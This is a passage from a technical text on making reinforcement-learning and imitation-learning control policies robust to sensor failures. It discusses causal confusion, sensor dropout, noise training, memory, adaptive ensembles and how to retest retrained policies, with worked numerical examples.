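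Differences in units can also make a policy rely more on one of two sensors that carry the same information. Suppose both weights start at zero, but sensor 1 reports 3x while sensor 2 reports x. Training changes sensor 1's weight three times as fast as sensor 2's, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect on the command. Sensor 1's contribution therefore grows nine times as fast, and the contributions end at 0.9 and 0.1. Rescaling the inputs before training prevents this particular imbalance.

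Policies can also learn to use a signal that has no value for the task. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's behaviour very well in the recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained with the dashboard hidden, drives well.

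Causal confusion is the mistake of treating an effect of an action as its cause. It is hard to detect in recordings because successive actions are so similar. If a driver changes action once in 50 steps, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver 98 per cent of the time, even though it would never start braking on its own.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's observations. In Pong, this lowered the error on held-out recordings but lowered the reward when the policy played. They also cite driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. In all these cases, the reference policy without the extra channel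 does better even when every sensor works.

Reinforcement learning corrects some of these mistakes. A policy that waits for the brake light would crash in training and lose reward. But this works only if the policy's own actions break the misleading correlation, and some correlations hold no matter how the policy acts.

In the Atari version of Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained with PPO relied on the paddle. When the researchers hid it, the agents missed the ball, although the ball was still visible. In an example from *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), an agent that normally chooses the right move goes down and misses when the paddle is hidden.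 Hiding a paddle that is still in play is a fault in the observation, much like a mask over part of a camera image.

Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that receive a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from the agent's paddle to the ball. When they removed the relation to the opponent's paddle and trained again, the new agents no longer relied on the opponent. These agents therefore serve as a reference policy without that misleading input.

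Human players can be a reference too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's worse performance in a changed game doesn't prove that it learned the wrong thing, because the new version may be harder. They therefore studied versions that people handle at least as well as the original. In their online study, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. People adapted far better than the agents.

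Most of the changes in these games affect the rules or the objects rather than the sensors, but the same reasoning applies. If a human player succeeds, the changed task is possible. But people have years of experience with moving objects, so their success does not show that an agent could have learned the same skill from one game.

### Policies that never met a fault

Training a policy only with healthy sensors doesn't reward it for being able to cope with a broken one. The cart's reward during training is the same for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 as for equal weights, so the training algorithm did what the designer asked. This is a good defence of the algorithm, but it doesn't justify deploying the policy on a cart whose first sensor may fail.

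The objection is weaker when a reference policy trained only under nominal conditions can still cope with the fault. The Pong agents without the relation to the opponent's paddle did not need practice with a hidden opponent, and Verma and colleagues did not block any sensors while searching for their racing program. A comparison with a policy trained on the fault, such as the SAC policy trained with noise, instead shows what such training could have achieved.

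Heavy reliance on one sensor can also be the best choice under nominal conditions. Suppose sensor 1's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm and sensor 2's have one of 3 cm. The best weighted average gives each sensor a weight in proportion to 1/σ², which is 1 to 1/9, or 0.9 and 0.1. These are the same weights that an unlucky start or a change of units can produce. While both sensors work, the cart's typical distance from its target is

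√((w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²)/(1 − 0.2²))

| Weights | Typical distance, both sensors working | Typical distance, sensor 1 dead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.97 cm | Grows without limit |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.16 cm | 2.1 cm |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.61 cm | 2.1 cm |

Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 keep the cart near its target after sensor 1 fails, but they make its typical distance from the target 20 per cent larger while both sensors work. Equal weights increase that distance much more and don't help further under this fault. A designer should accept the 20 per cent increase if sensor 1 is expected to fail and a runaway cart is dangerous, but might keep weights of 0.9 and 0.1 if the sensor almost never fails and someone can stop the cart by hand.

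## Retraining for sensor failure and testing again

If the cart's first sensor is likely to fail, its designer can repair the policy in four ways.

| Repair | What changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | The policy practises with inaccurate readings | It may respond too weakly to accurate ones |
| Sensor dropout | The policy practises with whole channels missing | It may do worse when every sensor works |
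| Memory | The policy receives past readings as well as current ones | An outage may outlast the memory |
| Adaptation during operation | The weights keep changing after training | The policy may learn from its own mistakes |

Each repair produces a new policy, so the old test results no longer apply.

### Noise in training

Noise during training makes a sensor channel less useful, so the policy learns to rely on that channel less. Training with noise helped the SAC walkers, which had noise on one reading, and the humanoid policy CAP, which learned to clean up its depth images. But a policy may tolerate noise without this training.

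In *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020) simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder. Vortices break away behind the cylinder and increase its drag. A policy trained with a variant of PPO read 12 pressure sensors and controlled two jets, at the top and bottom of the cylinder. Without noise, it reduced the drag by 18.4 per cent.

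The noise in the test had a standard deviation of σ times the average pressure. The middle column compares the noise with the amplitude of the pressure changes the policy has to follow.

| σ | Noise relative to the signal | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.4% |
| 0.05 | 3 times | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 6 times | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 14.2% |
| 1 | 50 times | 13.1% |

These results come from a policy trained without noise. The researchers also trained batches of 20 policies at different noise levels up to σ = 0.1 and tested them at levels up to σ = 1. The policies trained without noise were slightly more robust overall.

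Paris and colleagues attribute the robustness to feedback. If a bad reading causes a wrong jet, the next readings show its effect on the flow and the policy can correct it. The errors are also independent, so they partly cancel out. Another possible reason is that PPO randomly varies the policy's actions during training. Noisy readings affect the flow only through the jets, so the policies trained without noise may already have learned to correct similar errors.

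The advantage was small, and much of the test used far stronger noise than any of the policies had trained with. The result also doesn't cover a constant offset, which feedback from the same sensors may not reveal. But the result is still a good reason to test the existing policy with the expected noise before retraining it.

The same researchers also removed sensors permanently. Starting from a grid of 15 sensors, a second algorithm learned which readings it could replace with constants. Five sensors gave a drag reduction of about 18 per cent, and a single sensor gave about 11 per cent. A smaller set has fewer parts that can fail, but each remaining sensor has less backup, so the set needs its own single-channel tests.

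### Sensor dropout

The cart shows how dropout changes which policy is best. Suppose training minimises the squared distance from the target after one step, starting from 1 m. If both sensors always work, any weights that add up to 1.2 bring the cart exactly to the target, including 1.1 and 0.1. Now suppose sensor 1 is dead in a quarter of the training steps and sensor 2 in another quarter. The average squared distance becomes

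½(1.2 − w₁ − w₂)² + ¼(1.2 − w₂)² + ¼(1.2 − w₁)²

The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 0.72. If either sensor fails, the distance now shrinks to 48 per cent of its previous value at each step, but when both sensors work the cart overshoots, because each step multiplies the distance by 1.2 − 1.44 = −0.24.

The controller's weights are a compromise because they are the same in every situation. If the controller also receives a flag identifying the failed sensor, it can put a weight of 0.6 on each sensor when both work and 1.2 on the working sensor when one fails. It then reaches the target in one step in either case.

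In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies* (2025), Peri, Pandit and colleagues trained policies with such flags. They extended the sensor dropout of Liu and colleagues, who had used three sensors, to more sensors and more complex robots. A flag of 1 or 0 accompanies each group of body readings. Cameras need no flag because the policy uses a transformer, a network that accepts a varying number of inputs, to combine their images, and the program leaves out any that are missing. During training, the program picks a random subset of the channels, never all of them, and removes each channel in the subset with a fixed probability.

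In simulated manipulation tasks, a robot arm received colour and depth images from two viewpoints, four streams in all. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training seeds. The last two columns are also averaged over tests with different images missing.

| Task | Standard policy, all images | New network without dropout, images missing | New network with dropout, images missing |
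|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| Pick up household objects | 83 | 18 | 79 |
| Stack cubes | 96 | 15 | 82 |
| Open a drawer | 81 | 19 | 79 |
| Open a door | 76 | 28 | 77 |
| Average | 87 | 19 | 81 |

The last two columns use the same network, so the difference of more than 60 points comes from dropout. In a harder test with only one image stream left, the policies trained with dropout scored roughly 70 to 80 per cent of what the standard policy scored with all images. This comparison doesn't show how much dropout lowered their own scores in normal operation.

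The researchers also trained a policy with PPO for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and ran it on the real machine. They disabled the angle sensors on up to four unmotorized joints, the shin and tarsus of each leg. The table gives the time in seconds, averaged over two trials, that the robot took to walk 2.43 m and to turn once on the spot. The walk should take 9.7 seconds at the commanded speed, and the turn should take 24.

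| Failed sensors | Walk, standard | Walk, dropout | Turn, standard | Turn, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Left shin | Failed | 9.3 | Failed | 25.2 |
| Right shin | Failed | 9.2 | Failed | 25.4 |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 | 8.1 | 32.5 | 26.9 |
| Both shins | Failed | 8.7 | Failed | 25.4 |
| All four | Failed | 7.7 | Failed | 25.4 |

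The dropout policy could walk without any of the four sensors, so the standard policy failed because it had learned to rely on sensors it didn't need for walking. Some of the harm may have come from the replacement value, since the standard policy received zeros with no flag to mark the readings as missing. With all four sensors missing, the dropout policy walked about 27 per cent faster than commanded, although the standard policy was nearly as fast with healthy sensors.

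The motors' sensors stayed intact because the robot's low-level controller needs them, so the trials don't show what happens when one of those fails. Peri and colleagues also assume that something else has already detected the failure and set the right flag. The extra training time was negligible for Cassie (70.1 hours instead of 70), but training to pick up a cube took 20 hours instead of 13.

### Dropping the dominant input

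Random dropout can often remove inputs that the policy barely uses. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) instead removes whichever input the policy currently relies on most. Its policy learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and controls a two-armed robot using three cameras, a written instruction and motor currents, which change when the robot touches something.

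The policy is a transformer, which gives each piece of input an attention weight when it calculates an action. Adding up the weights for each type of input gives three shares, p, that sum to 1. At each training step, the program finds the type with the largest share and, at the next step, replaces all input of that type with zeros in some of the examples. The probability of replacement rises to 0.6, then returns to zero before training ends. A second change to the training rewards evenly spread attention:

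loss = imitation loss − 0.001 · H(p)

The entropy H is largest when all three shares are equal.

The researchers ran each policy five times on each of six tasks. In the vision-loss condition, all three cameras had a 10 per cent chance of failing together each time the policy planned its next short sequence of actions. The table gives the number of successes. The random version chose at random which input to drop and didn't use the entropy term.

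| Task | Standard, normal | Standard, vision loss | Targeted, normal | Targeted, vision loss | Random, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle up | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

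The standard policy lost 12 of its 14 successes under sensor failure, while the targeted version's total didn't change. The two had similar nominal totals, but the targeted version never closed the zipper because it couldn't grasp the tab. Reduced reliance on vision could explain that, since the tab is small. The difference could also be due to chance, since the standard policy closed the zipper in only three of five trials and the targeted version in none of five, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.17.

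It is less clear which part of the method helped. Before dropout began, the entropy term alone had brought the attention shares to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the motor currents, and they were the same at the end of training. A version with the entropy term and no dropout would show whether dropout adds anything. The random version's poor results don't show this, because that version differs in both the entropy term and the dropout.

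Since each interruption lasts only one planning step, repeating the last good image might also work, and it would be simpler than retraining. Shikada and colleagues did not compare this option with retraining. They also did not test a long loss of vision, when an old image would be less useful.

### Memory of past observations

A policy with memory can estimate a missing reading from earlier ones. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on four simulated control tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They combined PPO with a network without memory, three transformer-based networks and three recurrent networks, which update a summary of the past at every step. They trained each combination for a million steps with each of eight random seeds.

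With full observations, the plain network was often the best. The current reading contains most of what these tasks require, so memory adds little besides more weights to train. When the two-layer failure model removed about 40 per cent of the readings, the standard transformer had the highest median return. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that a transformer can pick out whichever past readings are available, whereas a gap can disrupt a recurrent network's running summary. UniTS, another transformer-based network, did badly in every setting, possibly because it processes each reading's history separately before combining them.

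The policies had trained under the same kind of failure as in the test, so the experiment shows which networks learn best while sensors are failing. It doesn't measure how brittle a policy trained with working sensors is. Training lasted only a million steps, so a network that simply learns faster would also do better. The ranking may not hold for long outages, because most outages in the experiment lasted a single step.

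Peri and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the Cassie robot's missing sensor reading from the previous ten steps, and passed its prediction to a standard policy. In simulation, the predictions were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps but much worse after 15 to 20, and the robot fell after about 250. A ten-step test would therefore have missed the problem. The likely cause is a feedback loop in which a small prediction error leads to an unusual movement, which makes the next prediction harder. Extending the history to 50 steps made no significant difference.

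Training can also combine memory with dropout. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) trains a transformer for four-legged robots on a sequence of past body readings and randomly removes some of the readings, so that the policy learns to work with different combinations of sensors.

### A limit on the average loss

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also derive a limit on how much return a policy can lose on average when sensors fail:

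average loss ≤ Lπ · LQ · 1/(1 − γ) · Σ (1 − uᵢ)hᵢ

The sum runs over all the readings. The example in the table has ten readings with the same values.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − uᵢ | Downtime, the share of steps on which reading i is missing | 0.4 |
| hᵢ | Average size of reading i, ignoring its sign | 0.8 |
| Lπ | The most the action can change per unit of error in the readings | 0.5 |
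| LQ | The most the expected return can change per unit of change in the action | 2 |
| 1/(1 − γ) | Horizon, roughly how many future steps count | 100, for γ = 0.99 |

The size of the reading matters because the model replaces a missing reading with zero, so the error equals the reading. In the example, the sum is 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the limit is 0.5 × 2 × 100 × 3.2 = 320. Halving the downtime would reduce the limit to 160.

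The limit can be too loose to be useful. If the policy earns a reward of 3 at every step, its discounted return is 3 × 100 = 300. When rewards can't be negative, the policy can't lose more than that, so a limit of 320 provides no information. Lπ and LQ are also hard to calculate for a neural network, because they describe its steepest response across all inputs.

The formula is more useful as a guide to repairs. For the cart, Lπ is the larger of the two weights, because losing a reading changes the command by that reading's weight times its size. Changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the limit by 44 per cent if the other terms stay the same.

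The proof assumes that the readings have a maximum size and that the failures follow a stable long-run pattern. It also assumes that whether a sensor is out is unrelated to the size of its reading at that moment. This is less plausible during a long outage, because the robot may already be falling without the sensor, and its readings may then be unusually large. The policy in the proof acts on one observation at a time, so the limit doesn't explain the advantage of memory.

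### Adaptation during operation

The remaining repair lets the policy keep learning after a sensor fails. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) combine several recurrent networks into one policy and give each network a different random selection of the sensor readings. The networks first learn to imitate a policy trained with PPO. If a sensor then fails, the networks that don't receive its readings still work, and the others can learn from them.

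Each network proposes an action along with a variance, a number that is larger when the network is less certain. The program combines the proposals one at a time. If v is the variance of the consensus so far and vₙ that of the next proposal, the consensus moves towards the proposal by the fraction

k = v/(v + vₙ)

Suppose one network outputs a command of 0 with a variance of 0.01. A second, which receives the faulty reading, outputs 1 with a variance of 0.09. Then k = 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and the consensus is 0.1, close to the healthy network's output. After every step, the program adjusts both networks towards the consensus, giving more weight to the update of the network with the higher variance.

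The method fails if the wrong network is more confident. If the two variances were swapped, the consensus would be 0.9, and the healthy network would learn the mistake. An unfamiliar reading doesn't always make a network less certain, and the update doesn't depend on whether the consensus earned any reward.

In the main test, the researchers added a constant offset of 0.1 to one joint angle of the simulated robot Ant. They compared ensembles whose networks received each reading with a probability of 100, 70 or 50 per cent, using three random seeds for each. None of the ensembles could walk with frozen weights. When allowed to learn for 100 episodes, the 70 and 50 per cent ensembles regained almost all of their original performance, but the 100 per cent ensemble did not recover.

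Hiding readings therefore wasn't enough by itself, although it was in Cassie's dropout training. The difference may be that each network in the ensemble always lacks the same readings. A network that receives the faulty sensor's readings has never trained without them.

In one other test, an ensemble partly recovered after a joint reading on Ant dropped to zero. In another, an ensemble made HalfCheetah run farther before collapsing as noise on two readings increased. All the tests were simulations, and Lemmel and colleagues have not yet tried mixed failures of several sensors. A real robot might damage itself in the episodes before it recovers.

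An adapting policy needs three scores. The first is its performance under the fault with learning switched off, which is the usual degraded-sensor test. The second is its performance with learning on, including every fall while it adapts. The third is the adapted policy's performance after the sensor is restored, because a policy that has learned to compensate for an offset may steer wrongly once the offset is gone.

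### The retest

The following procedure tests a retrained policy:

1. Before retraining, set aside some fault types, severities and outage lengths that the new policy will not train with.
2. Retrain several copies with the repair, and several for the same time with healthy sensors.
3. Run the old and new policies on the same matched trials with healthy sensors.
4. Repeat the test that the old policy failed, using new random faults, and then run the faults set aside in step 1.
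5. Repeat all the single-channel tests, along with the important pairs.

The copies retrained with healthy sensors show how much of any improvement comes from extra training alone.

Held-out faults are necessary because a policy may learn to handle only the fault it practised with. Lemmel and colleagues say that fixed policies trained for robustness can cope only with the faults their designers anticipated. The tests of masked training, targeted dropout and memory all removed readings in much the same way as the training did. A policy that trained with missing readings should also be tested with a stuck value, an offset and a delay. If its training outages lasted up to 20 steps, the test could include outages of 50 and 200 steps. Once the designer changes the policy in response to a held-out result, that fault is no longer held out, so it is best to save a few faults for testing the final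 version.

A policy that uses flags needs two more tests. In one, the flag arrives several steps after the sensor fails, as it would with a real fault detector. In the other, the flag reports a failure even though the sensor is working.

Suppose a driving policy relies heavily on GPS, and its designer retrains it with GPS dropout. The table gives invented success rates in per cent.

| Test | Old policy | New policy |
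|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensors | 90 | 86 |
| GPS missing, as in training | 25 | 84 |
| GPS stuck, held out | 20 | 40 |
| Wheel counter missing | 85 | 35 |

The repair costs 4 points when the sensors work and gains 59 when the GPS is missing. If q is the share of runs with missing GPS and nothing else ever fails, the new policy is better overall when

59q > 4(1 − q)

This is true when q is above 4/63, or about 6.3 per cent. If the GPS usually freezes instead of going silent, the gain is only 20 points and the threshold rises to 4/24, or about 17 per cent.

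The last row shows that the policy now depends on the wheel counter, a weakness that repeating only the GPS test would have missed. If the GPS and the wheel counter each go missing in 5 per cent of runs, never together, the old policy succeeds in 86.5 per cent of all runs and the new one in 83.4 per cent, so retraining has made the car less reliable. Dependence also shifted between sensors during targeted dropout, where the dominant input alternated between vision (51 per cent of the training steps with dropout) and the motor currents (45 per cent). The designer could now retrain the policy with dropout on both the GPS and the wheel counter, then restart the retest from step 1.
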